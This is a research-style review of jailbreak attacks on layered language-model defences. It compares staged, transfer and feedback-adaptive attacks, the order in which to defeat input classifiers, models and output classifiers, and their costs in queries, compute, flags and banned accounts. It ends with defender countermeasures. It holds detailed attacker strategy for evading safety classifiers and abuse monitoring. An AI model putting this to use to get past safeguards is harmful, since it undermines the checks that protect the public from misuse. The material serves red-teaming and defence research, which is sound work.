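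An attacker with a stand-in does most of the searching away from the target, and the result depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the target. If one prepared attempt in ten also works on the target, and these successes are independent, the attacker needs about ten queries to the target. If no attempts transfer, more searching on the stand-in won't help. A staged attack can use much less informative feedback. The one that McKenzie and colleagues ran directly on their pipeline used only pass-or-block results to search for ways past the classifiers.

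The two approaches can also be combined. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that future staged attacks could check that the earlier components still work while targeting a later layer. This would keep the simple signal of a staged attack and reduce the disturbance to earlier components.

### What depends on real classifiers

The numbers of attempts calculated above and the limit for an attacker who sees only complete success both follow from the stated probabilities, so no experiment on language models could overturn them. Experiments can show whether a real pipeline resembles the search problem, which is doubtful in several respects.

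An attacker may not need a separate component for each real layer, because the same disguise may get past several of them. If two independent layers each let through 1% of attempts, a blind attacker needs 10,000 tries to pass both. If the layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the two-layer identity gives a joint pass rate of 0.505%, and the attacker needs only 198 tries. A staged attack on two independent layers takes about 200 tries, so staging saves nothing when the correlation is this strong.

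Defences of the same type seem to overlap. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, 73% of the behaviours that the attacker obtained from Qwen despite spotlighting could also be obtained despite the self-reminder. If the two defences failed independently, about 60% would be expected, so the overlap is real but moderate. This overlap is in which requests succeed, and the attacker may have needed a different prompt for each defence.

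Some layers add little to an attacker's work. Of the 800 attack prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard on Vicuna, one of the two probes blocked only 30. A layer that lets through 96% of an attacker's prompts multiplies the expected number of tries by only 1.04. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800, so it accounted for nearly all the difficulty. In such a stack, staged and joint attacks take about the same number of tries, however many layers the developer lists.

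Simon warns that the safe example may exaggerate the saving because it treats every arrangement as equally likely. A person or a language model instead starts with plausible attempts, some of which may already get past several layers. Attacking all the layers together then takes fewer attempts, which reduces the advantage of attacking them one at a time. Starting with plausible attempts may also help explain why hiding the replies made little difference to the attacker on Qwen, although that experiment did not test whether knowing which layer blocked an attempt would have helped.

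Some pipelines can be defeated one layer at a time. The staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues got past a pipeline that had blocked their persuasive paraphrases of the same requests. But the staged attack also involved far more searching, so the comparison does not show how much of its success came from attacking the layers separately.

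## Which layer is attacked first, and when the order can be swapped

Where an attacker who works on one layer at a time starts depends largely on what the attacker can observe. The same input classifier could sit in front of a model that refuses every harmful request or one that answers them all. When the classifier blocks a request, the attacker sees the same message in either case, and so learns nothing about the model or the output classifier behind it.

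A step that needs the model's replies must come after the step that gets requests past the input classifier, but a step that uses no replies can come before it. For example, an attacker could rewrite a list of requests with a fixed set of persuasion techniques before sending anything to the target.

### Which orders are possible

A staged attack on the usual pipeline has three steps, one each for the input classifier, the model and the output classifier. An attacker with semi-separable access can query only the whole pipeline but can tell which layer blocked an attempt. With this access, the step against the output classifier has to come last if it uses that classifier's verdicts. The output classifier passes refusals as harmless text, so its verdict is useful only once a request has passed the input classifier and the model has given a harmful answer.

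That leaves only the order of the other two steps open:

| Step against the model | Possible orders |
|---|---|
| Uses the model's replies | Input classifier, model, output classifier |
| Uses no replies | Input classifier, model, output classifier; or model, input classifier, output classifier |

The general procedure in *STACK* starts with the input classifier. In their experiment, McKenzie and colleagues started with the model instead, because their persuasive paraphrases needed no feedback. They add in a note that any non-adaptive attack could replace the paraphrases, and that an attacker with an adaptive attack on the model would swap the first two steps.

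Here, an attack step is "adaptive" if it depends on the target's replies. An attacker might use detailed knowledge of how the developer trained the model to design a rewriting method, and could still apply it first as long as the rewriting does not depend on those replies.

The rule is less strict when the input classifier lets some attempts through. If a share $s$ of attempts pass it, the attacker needs on average $k/s$ queries to get $k$ responses that depend on the model. If the model then complies with a share $c$ of those attempts, $k$ verdicts from the output classifier take

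$$\frac{k}{s\,c}$$

queries. With $s$ at 20% and $c$ at 25%, 20 verdicts from the output classifier take 400 queries. The input classifier blocks 320 of them and the model refuses another 60. An attacker could start with the output classifier under these conditions, but would waste 19 queries out of every 20.

The rule also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can query each layer separately can work on them in any order. If the attacker can't tell whether the filter or the model rejected a prompt, they may keep changing wording that the model would have accepted. The transfer version of the staged attack avoids this problem by preparing the classifier steps on a stand-in pipeline, where the attacker can see every result.

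In some designs, the first check decides whether the later layers apply. The early version of the defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* used a classifier to decide which requests got any added protection. The 116 harmful requests that it wrongly cleared accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that design. An attacker who gets past this kind of check also bypasses the later layers, so the order of the remaining attack steps no longer matters.

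### What each order costs the attacker

In the model-first order, the attacker first rewrites the requests without feedback, then looks for a way past the input classifier. In the filter-first order, the attacker first gets past the input classifier, then revises the requests based on the model's replies.

In the model-first order, the attacker finishes rewriting the request for the model before working on the filter. The input classifier scores the whole request, so a later change aimed at the model can push the score back over the threshold. The rewriting is also done away from the target, so it causes no flags there. But the attacker can't learn from refusals while rewriting, and finds out whether the model accepts the request only after finishing the work on the filter. Preparing many versions of each request reduces the risk that the model refuses them all.

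Attacking the filter first lets the attacker learn from the model, but the attacker then keeps changing the text that passed the filter. Each revision may trigger the filter again, in which case the model gives no reply.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker wants 20 replies from the model, and the input classifier blocks 80% of the revised requests. One query in five reaches the model, so the attacker needs 100 queries on average and leaves 80 flags if the service records every block.

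| Share of revisions the filter blocks | Queries for 20 replies | Flags from the input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 |
| 95% | 400 | 380 |

The true number of flags would probably be higher, because the output classifier may also flag any of the 20 replies that are harmful answers.

A short calculation shows when feedback is worth this price. Let $a$ be the chance that the model complies with a request rewritten without feedback, and $b$ the chance that it complies with one revised in the light of its replies. Let $s_0$ and $s$ be the shares of each kind that pass the input classifier. Leaving aside the work of getting past the filter in the first place, the filter-first order gets more harmful answers per query if $s\,b > s_0\,a$, or

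$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{s_0}{s}.$$

If 90% of the finished requests pass but only 20% of the revised ones do, feedback has to make each revised request that reaches the model 4.5 times as likely to succeed to match the finished ones' overall success rate.

The test on Qwen suggests a much smaller benefit from seeing the replies. With ten attempts against the layered defence, the attacker succeeded on 41 of 100 behaviours without seeing the replies and on 48 when it could see them. If all behaviours were equally hard, these totals would imply success rates of about 5.1% and 6.3% per attempt, a ratio of 1.2. The filter-first order would then be better only if revised requests passed the filter at least four fifths as often as finished ones.

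This is a rough guide at best, because the difference between 41 and 48 could be due to chance and the behaviours were not equally hard. The defence also returned a refusal whenever its check on the answer found harm, so the attacker could not tell whether the check or the model had refused. An attacker who could tell might have learned more from the same number of replies.

But if the fixed rewriting never works, $a$ is zero, and any feedback that leads to an occasional success is worth having, however many revisions the filter blocks. The contests Jain and colleagues ran between frontier models were closer to this case, since attackers without any history won none of 36. The model-first order therefore suits targets on which a fixed jailbreak still works. If none of the attacker's fixed jailbreaks work, the attacker has to use the filter-first order, where learning about the model means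 triggering the filter.

### The staged attack on an open pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues tested the model-first order on a pipeline they built from open models. The target was Qwen3-14B. Both classifiers were copies of Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, prompted with instructions and a few examples to act as filters. They set the thresholds for a 15% false refusal rate. The attacker had black-box access and could tell which layer had blocked an attempt.

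The baseline attack, PAP, used persuasive paraphrases, with 40 attempts per request. On ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use, it succeeded on 99% of requests against the model alone and 0% against the full pipeline. Two other non-adaptive attacks also scored 0% against the pipeline.

The staged attack still began with the paraphrases. The researchers then used pass-or-block feedback to search for a way past the input classifier, and then the output classifier. In the best of four runs, the combined attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

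The scores for the request about a chemical attack show what each step contributed:

| Version of the request | Input classifier's score (blocks at 0.047) | Model's response | Output classifier's score (blocks at 0.011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0000 | Refused | 0.0007 |
| Persuasive paraphrase | 0.9998 | Complied | 0.9964 |
| Full staged attack | 0.0141 | Complied | 0.0019 |

The paraphrase completely changed the model's response but barely changed the input classifier's score. An attacker who sent it to the pipeline would have seen only a block at the input, and could not have told that the model would comply. A feedback-adaptive attack on the model would therefore have had no model responses to adapt to. The fixed paraphrase could still go first because it worked whether or not the attacker knew it had.

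The 71% is the best result rather than a typical one. McKenzie and colleagues chose four combinations of components that had each done well against their own layer, and the combinations varied in how well they worked on the whole pipeline. An attacker can run several searches and keep the best, so the highest figure fairly measures what that much effort can achieve, but it is less useful for predicting the result of a single run. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other target models and with StrongREJECT, the broader set of requests, the attack success rate was above 30% even in the worst case.

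The components of a staged attack can interfere with each other. The staged attack fell 28 points short of the 99% that the paraphrases achieved on the unprotected model. The classifiers seem to have caused little of this loss, because the best combination did almost as well against the full pipeline as against the model alone. Most of the loss came from the added components, which sometimes made the model's answers less helpful or took them off topic.

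The researchers guarded against only part of this problem. While working on the output classifier, they counted an attempt as a failure if the input classifier blocked it, which preserved their earlier progress against the input classifier. They did not similarly check whether the model's answers remained useful.

Later work suggests that an attack can avoid most of this loss. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compares several jailbreaks on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests. With *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack on classifiers, the classifier failed to block 92–100% of the requests, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. None of the other jailbreaks combined high evasion with a small loss on all three models. Loss of capability is a different measure from the share of requests that get a harmful answer, so the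 5% figure can't be compared directly with the 28 points.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), who developed the attack, also dealt with the model first in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They used a fixed, human-written jailbreak to get past the model's refusals, and used automated search only against the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The search triggered a large number of flags. They note that people have regularly got past models' safety training but have struggled with dedicated classifiers. The model-first order suits that situation because the attacker uses the feedback on the harder layer.

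In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues list several limits on how far the result carries over. Their models were probably much smaller than those in commercial systems, and their classifiers were not trained on extensive purpose-made data. The requests were in English and mostly about weapons.

The researchers withheld the request from the output classifier in this pipeline so that a disguise aimed at the input classifier would not also affect the last check. An exchange classifier does receive the request, so every change made for the input classifier also changes the input to the last check. This makes the steps harder to separate, and a staged attack may need to revisit the request while working on the last layer.

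McKenzie and colleagues also attacked two commercial systems layer by layer, using somewhat different methods. On 100 harmful questions about biological weapons, they reached a 79% success rate against Claude Opus 4, and 100% when a language model could rephrase the questions. The persuasive paraphrases that had worked on Qwen failed against Opus 4. Anthropic and OpenAI, which developed the other system, confirmed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

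The Opus 4 test also showed that, although an attacker can see the input classifier's verdicts because it is the first layer, they are useful only if they vary. The automated search failed when it started from scratch because the classifier blocked every attempt, so nothing indicated which attempts were better. The search succeeded only after people had found an approach that sometimes worked.

### Evidence on swapping the steps

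No published study appears to have run both orders on the same pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues ran only the model-first order and based their note about the swap on what an attacker can observe. That reasoning is enough to support the claim that an adaptive step has to follow the filter step, but which order works better in practice is unknown.

The closest experiment is about the order in which an attacker applies two rewriting methods to the same request. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple methods on 520 harmful requests. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model, all now old. The attacker used no feedback, and the researchers placed no separate filters around the models.

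The order of the methods made a clear difference, mainly because the second method rewrote the first method's output. Methods that scrambled the characters of a request usually combined badly when they came first, leaving few requests in which both changes were still recognisable. The strongest single method succeeded on 47–70% of requests when used alone. It did worse in combination, and its success rate generally fell further when it came first than when it came second.

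Depending on the target, only 5–14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) kept both changes recognisable and did better than either method alone. No pair did better than both of its methods on all three models. These figures may still overstate the benefit of combining methods, because Bugnot and colleagues counted any improvement and scored each pair only on requests where both changes had survived, while they scored the single methods on all 520 requests.

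These results qualify the rule that a step without feedback can go anywhere in the order. Such a step needs no information from the filter step, so it can come before or after it, but the order may change the resulting text and its effect on the model. Swapping two fixed steps could therefore change the attack success rate even though neither uses feedback.

A direct comparison would need three conditions, because moving from the model-first to the filter-first order usually changes two things at once:

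| Condition | Order | Does the rewriting use the model's replies? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Model first | No |
| B | Filter first | No |
| C | Filter first | Yes |

Comparing A with B would isolate the effect of order, and comparing B with C would isolate the effect of feedback. All three conditions would need the same pipeline, requests, attacker model and total number of queries, including those spent on the filter. Researchers should also report what share of revised requests the input classifier blocked in condition C, because the calculation above depends heavily on that share and none of these studies measured it.

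### The order in which the defences run

The developer also chooses the order in which the defences process a request or a document. Alotaibi and Ahmed noted that one safeguard can change what the next one receives. An attacker who knows the order might therefore be able to plan for those changes.

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this for prompt injection. The researchers combined 13 defences into 65 stacks and tested them on AgentDojo, the standard set of agent tasks. Some defences mark or clean untrusted text, while others limit the tools an agent can use or check its actions before it takes them.

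In one case, the order of two defences affected whether an agent correctly copied the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence added a marker to text from outside, and the other removed anything that looked like a command but skipped very short text. When the marking came first, it made the title long enough for the other defence to process, and that defence deleted "Help" as a command. In the opposite order, the agent copied the title correctly in the first comparison and in three repeats.

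For three of the stacks, Chen and colleagues also tested attacks written with knowledge of the defences and their order. They then ran the same attacks on an agent with no defences.

| Stack | Fixed attacks (240 runs) | Tailored attacks (100 runs) | Tailored attacks, no defences (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary markers and a limit on tools | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| A check on actions and a text cleaner | 0% | 11% | 44% |
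| Four defences: marking, two cleaners and a check on actions | 0% | 8% | 14% |

The tailored attacks beat the fixed ones on all three stacks. With 100 runs per stack, the 95% intervals are about 4–15% for the two 8% results and 6–19% for the 11% result, so the improvement is clear but the differences between the stacks are not.

Some of the improvement may have come from better attacks in general. The attacks tailored to the action check and cleaner succeeded 44% of the time on the undefended agent, compared with 13.3% for the fixed attacks, so they would probably have done better against many defences. The attacks tailored to the other two stacks were only slightly stronger than the fixed ones there, at 18% and 14%, so their success against the defences is better evidence that the tailoring itself helped.

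It is still unclear whether knowing the order of the defences helped, because the attacks used knowledge of both the defences and their order. Testing an attacker who knew the defences but had the wrong order would help to separate the two effects. The main tests also ran each combination of defences in only one order, so they can't show whether a different order would have been safer.

The four-defence stack protected no better against tailored attacks than the stack of markers and a tool limit, and it was far less useful. Without any attack, its agent completed 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, while the agent with markers and a tool limit completed 31. The four-defence stack may have scored 0% against fixed attacks in large part because its agent rarely completed anything, including what an attacker wanted.

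Chen and colleagues also ran an automated search that used knowledge of the stack and feedback from earlier attempts, making up to five attempts per task. It succeeded on 1 of 10 tasks against the markers and tool limit, 1 of 8 against the action check and cleaner, and 1 of 10 against all four defences. The samples were small because the researchers kept only tasks that the agent could complete under all three stacks without an attack. One success in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%, so these results show that the search can succeed but are too few to establish how often it does.

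The attack that beat the four-defence stack failed when the researchers replayed it on the undefended agent. Their explanation is that the search had fitted the attack to text the defences had already altered. This was a single success, so chance could also explain the difference.

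## What each kind of attack costs in computing, queries and flags

A jailbreak takes preparation, queries to the target and expert time, and it can raise flags. Preparation is the computing and the work by other models done away from the target. Queries take time and cost money, and services limit how many a user can make. Flags have no effect at first, but enough of them can get an account banned. Experts spend time finding an attack and making it work. A feedback-adaptive attack searches on the target, where the service can see it, while a transfer attack does most of its searching during preparation.

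### Computing and queries

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 attacks on ten models and recorded what each attack used per harmful request on one of them, Llama-3-8B. Five of the attacks show the range:

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Uses feedback | Tokens | Seconds | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code template | No | 889 | 15 | 57.5% |
| Persuasive paraphrases (PAP) | No | 13,790 | 48 | 39.0% |
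| Random changes (Best-of-N) | No | 28,781 | 127 | 11.0% |
| Attacker model that reads replies (PAIR) | Yes | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% |
| Search guided by token probabilities | Yes | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% |

The most expensive attack used 500 times as many tokens as the cheapest, but at a dollar per million tokens it would cost only 44 cents per request. Its success rate was high against some targets, but against Claude 3.7 Sonnet it succeeded on 5% of requests, while the code template succeeded on 40%.

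*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on five models under the same limit of 100 calls per request. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which builds on its best attempts, had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, by 96.0% to 91.5%. On this model, feedback saved queries early on but did not raise the final success rate. On GPT-4o, feedback did raise the final rate, and TAP finished at 85.0%, compared with 54.5% for Best-of-N.

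Another attack chooses its next strategy from the target's reply. Its success rate was 92.0% on Llama-3.1-8B but only 16.0% on gpt-oss-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. He et al. suggest that this model's very uniform refusals gave the attack little information for choosing its next strategy. That can't be the whole explanation, because Best-of-N doesn't use replies and also did worse on gpt-oss-120B, at 71.0%.

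An attacker can make fewer queries by doing more preparation. One attack in the same comparison used the attacker's own model to rewrite each prompt, and checked the result, before sending anything to the target. It averaged 3.9 calls to the target and succeeded on 98.7% of requests, but it made many more calls to the attacker's model. Such figures are worth comparing only within a study. For example, Best-of-N scored 96% on Llama-3.1-8B in this comparison but 11% on the slightly older Llama that Xu and colleagues tested.

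Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted arithmetic operations instead of queries. Succeeding on half of all requests to Qwen2.5-7B took about 23 trillion operations per request with ready-made templates, 39 trillion with PAIR, and 400 trillion with a white-box search using the model's gradients. Compared with the 0.5-billion-parameter version, the 7B model required twenty times as many operations for the gradient search but less than three times as many for the templates. The larger model was therefore much better protected against the gradient search than against the templates. Even the gradient search took only 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, which at two dollars an hour costs at most ten cents per request.

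### The staged attack and its transfer version

McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack on a layered pipeline took 507 GPU-hours, or about $1,000, and its best run reached an attack success rate of 71%. The transfer version took 15 GPU-hours, or about $30, followed by 40 queries per request, and reached 33%.

These figures are not directly comparable because the attackers had different access. The staged attack used the target's own pass and block decisions, including which stage made each one. The transfer version used numerical scores from a stand-in pipeline, and the target was supposed to reveal only whether an answer came through. Scores are more informative than blocks, so the search on the stand-in needed fewer steps. The stand-in's input classifier also had shorter instructions, so each test took less computing.

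Both totals exclude the computing used to try different settings, which the researchers call considerable. Because the totals are in GPU-hours, they also exclude the fees for the commercial model that wrote the persuasive paraphrases.

A larger omission is the number of queries in the staged attack, which McKenzie and colleagues don't report. About 436 of the 507 GPU-hours went to attacking the output classifier, because each test of that layer required the model to write an answer. The researchers hosted the target themselves, so much of the $1,000 paid for running the system under attack. An outsider would instead send queries to a commercial service. The published settings imply roughly ten million queries across all the runs, and between 300,000 and 500,000 for the searches behind any one finished combination. The service could have flagged every one that it blocked.

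The transfer version's count of 40 queries is also too low, because it leaves out the tests on the target's own components that the researchers used to pick the best candidates. An attacker who couldn't test the components separately would have to try combinations on the whole pipeline, which would take more queries, or accept a worse choice. For two thirds of the requests, all 40 attempts failed, and a service that bans accounts after ten flags might have banned the attacker long before the last attempt.

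Both versions need preparation only once, because the parts aimed at the classifiers worked across requests. Spread over 100 requests, the staged attack's $1,000 cost comes to $10 per request.

### A few hundred dollars and hundreds of thousands of queries

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack that learned only whether each attempt was blocked. The paper reports that the attack got past the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 660,000 queries, for about $330, and past GPT-5's input classifier after 800,000 queries, for about $210.

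Graders checked the resulting answers to unseen questions about biological misuse for specific technical details. The average score on Claude rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% with some further prompting. On GPT-5 it reached 75.6%. These averages are not attack success rates, and Davies and colleagues specify that they cover only non-empty responses.

The one universal jailbreak from Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 took human testers about 3,700 hours, or $74,000 of labour at $20 an hour. The automated attack cost far less to run but took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help from UK AISI. If that researcher cost $2,000 a week, four weeks would cost $8,000, about 24 times as much as the queries to Claude.

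Flags would probably have cost the most, but the testers' accounts were exempt from bans. UK AISI expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. It reports that the attack triggered many flags, but not how many. If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and the service banned each account after 100 flags, the attack would use up 3,300 accounts. Replacing them at a dollar each would cost ten times as much as the queries, assuming nobody noticed the pattern across accounts. Both companies have since added defences against this attack.

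### Transfer from open models to frontier systems

The evidence from 2026 on how often prepared attacks also work on frontier systems is very uneven. *ContextualJailbreak* reports the most successful transfers. It ran an evolutionary search on gpt-oss-120B, without contacting the eventual targets. The search succeeded on 40% of requests after 10 attempts per request and on 90% after 100. The paper then replayed 40 attacks that had produced the most harmful answers, unchanged, on closed models. *JailBound* (2026) ran the same kind of test with a smaller stand-in, Qwen2.5-14B. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used altered images prepared on a model with 7 billion parameters.

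| Study and stand-in | Target | Success after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| *ContextualJailbreak*, gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 | 70% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |
| *JailBound*, Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) |
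| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) |

The image attacks barely transferred, and on Claude they did worse than plain requests. The 26% on GPT-5 looks like a modest success only if the no-attack figures are ignored. The paper attributes the failure to the difference in size between the stand-in model and the targets.

The 70% figures probably overstate the attack's success. They are shares of 40 selected attacks, not of all requests, and the judge was gpt-oss-120B, the same model the attacks had been developed on. They also count answers that were nearly complete. Only 17.5% of the attacks got a fully harmful answer from GPT-5, and 7.5% from Claude Opus 4.7. With 40 attacks per model, 17.5% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 32%, but the gap between the Claude models and the other two is too large to be chance. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B both come from OpenAI, which might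 have helped the attacks work on GPT-5, though they did equally well on Google's model.

These rates mainly reflect the models' own refusals. *ContextualJailbreak* takes its requests from HarmBench, where only one of six categories covers chemical and biological harm, the area that the strictest classifiers guard. The 33% that McKenzie and colleagues measured on open models is better evidence of transfer against a full pipeline, even with its generous selection step.

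How often an attack transfers to the target depends heavily on the stand-in model it was found on. Attacks found on an 8-billion-parameter model worked on gpt-oss-120B only 2% of the time, and those found on gpt-oss-20B worked 24% of the time. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120B worked on those two smaller models 70% and 72% of the time. Size only partly explains this, because attacks from the 8-billion-parameter model also worked 64% of the time on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was easier to break than gpt-oss-20B. An attacker apparently does best with a stand-in at least as hard to break as the target, but there may be no such open model for the strongest commercial systems.

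More computing may not make up for a poor stand-in for the target model. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and used them on one with 8 billion. The attack success rate rose quickly to 15% and then levelled off. They conclude that the quality of the attack and the strength of the target limit the success rate, not the amount of computing. But their runs had only ten steps, so a much longer search might have raised the rate further.

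Attacks that were never fitted to a target model can work almost as well on a new one. In tests by Xu and colleagues, persuasive paraphrases kept on average 90% of their success rate on a new model, while the search guided by token probabilities kept 46%. The new models were small and open, so the result may not hold for frontier systems.

For comparison, *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports a feedback-adaptive attack on Claude Haiku 5.5, a more recent model. It succeeded on 14% of requests with 5 queries each and 31% with 40. Each extra success gained by going from 5 queries to 40 therefore took up to about 180 more queries. The transfers to Claude models had similar success rates of 15–21%, but the requests, judges and models all differed.

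### The four costs side by side

| Cost | Non-adaptive | Feedback-adaptive | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Xu and colleagues: 889 tokens per request for a code template, 13,790 for paraphrases | Xu and colleagues: 74,162 tokens per request for PAIR, including its work on the target. McKenzie and colleagues: 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000, including running the target | McKenzie and colleagues: 15 GPU-hours, about $30. *ContextualJailbreak*: up to 100 attempts per request on the stand-in |
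| Queries to the target | He and colleagues: up to 8 per request for code templates, 42.5 on average for Best-of-N | He and colleagues: 40.3 per request on average for TAP. UK AISI: 660,000 and 800,000 to develop reusable attacks | *ContextualJailbreak*: 1 per saved attack. McKenzie and colleagues: 40 per request, plus selection |
| Flags | No count; at most one per query | No count; UK AISI reports many | No count; none at the target during preparation |
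| Expert time | No measurement; low if the template is public | UK AISI: months to develop, weeks to reproduce | No measurement |

None of these studies counted flags, although flags may determine whether an attack is possible at all on an ordinary account. The table also mixes what an attacker needs for each request with what an attacker needs only once. The 660,000 queries produced an attack that worked on many questions, while the 40 queries for TAP produced at most one answer.

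The time an expert needs depends more on the target than on the type of attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute says skilled testers take about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A beginner might never succeed without a published attack to copy.

### When a blocked query costs more

Counting queries treats a blocked attempt and an unnoticed one as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a different measure:

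$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $c_0$ the small cost of each query, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number of queries the classifier flags, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra cost of each flag. They applied the formula to image-classifier attacks that used only the classifier's decisions. The classifier flagged at least half of the queries in every attack they examined, and 84% in one.

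Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to trigger fewer flags. This cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but sometimes required too many extra queries to be worthwhile. One redesigned attack reduced flags by a factor of less than two but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. They estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flag is about 1,000 times as harmful to the attacker as an unflagged query.

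Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, show how to estimate that ratio. An account on the social network X can make 2,400 posts a day, and they assume that it is suspended after 10 flagged posts. If the attacker opens a new account whenever the current one reaches either limit, a flag uses up a tenth of an account and an ordinary post uses up 1/2,400, so a flag uses up 240 times as much. An attack with 100 flags and a million unflagged posts would need 10 new accounts because of the flags and about 400 because of the posts. An attacker who makes many extra posts to avoid flags can therefore need more accounts than one who accepts some flags.

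A fixed price per flag assumes that the attacker can always buy another account. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may then do more than close one account. If each flag independently has a 1% chance of ending the attack, the chance of surviving $F$ flags is $0.99^F$, which is 67% after 40 flags, 37% after 100 and about 0.004% after 1,000. On these assumptions, an attack that triggers hundreds of thousands of flags is practically impossible, however much the attacker can spend.

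Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, bring the number of queries into the success rate itself. A success after $K$ additional queries, out of a maximum of $N$, scores

$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

and a failure scores zero. On one of three small models, PAIR's rate of 60% falls to 48%, while a single persuasive paraphrase keeps its 61%. The penalty is mild, since a success on the very last query still earns 0.8. All three of PAIR's scores fall by exactly a fifth, the largest reduction the formula allows. The measure also ignores queries spent on failed requests and does not separate flagged queries from the rest, so it understates what a noisy attack would cost on a monitored service.

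When avoiding flags matters most, a transfer attack is the better choice for an attacker who wants only a few answers. Suppose an adaptive search triggers 10,000 flags, and the finished attack triggers 5 more per request and succeeds on 71% of requests. Suppose also that a transfer attack triggers no flags in preparation but 30 per request, and succeeds on 33% of requests.

| Requests | Flags per successful answer, adaptive | Flags per successful answer, transfer |
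|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,415 | 91 |
| 100 | 148 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 91 |

At about 170 requests, the adaptive attack starts to draw fewer flags per request than the transfer attack, because the flags from its search are spread over all the requests. But if the service permanently bans the attacker after 100 flags, the adaptive search never finishes, while the transfer attack can try about three requests and gets one answer on average.

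The balance also depends on how well attacks transfer. If each saved attack works independently with probability $\tau$, the attacker can expect $(1-\tau)/\tau$ failures before a success. That is fewer than one at the 70% transfer rate measured on GPT-5, about six at the 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 49 at the 2% for attacks transferred from the smallest stand-in model to gpt-oss-120B. A ban after ten flags would rarely stop an attacker with the 70% rate but would usually stop one with the 2% rate.

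## What defenders can change, and what it costs them

A developer can remove some of what an attack depends on. In a staged attack, the attacker needs to know which layer blocked each attempt. An adaptive search needs many attempts, and a transfer attack needs a good stand-in for the target model. Most countermeasures remove only one of these.

### Hiding which layer blocked a request

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, whichever layer produced them. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the service can have the model write the refusal. They also recommend running every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it, so that an early block takes as long as a late one. If both measures worked perfectly, the attacker in the earlier search problem would need a million tries instead of 300. No published experiment appears to have run the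 same staged attack with and without these measures, so their effect on a real pipeline is unknown.

To make a filter's blocks look like the model's own refusals, a developer has to closely match their format and timing as well as their wording. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, used these three signals to tell the two apart. On new prompts, their method had an average F1 score of 98%, which combines how many blocks it caught with how often it was right. An attacker could manage with much less accuracy, since reports that were wrong 10% of the time less than doubled the number of tries in the search problem.

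Timing is probably the most expensive to match. The filters and the model run one after another, so their delays add up. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. A block by the input classifier has to arrive as late as a refusal by the model to pass for one, which might mean two seconds. Honest users whose requests are blocked by mistake wait longer, and the service pays for the model's work on requests it has already rejected. The added cost is small if the classifier blocks one request in a thousand, but an automated attack can add hundreds of thousands of blocked requests.

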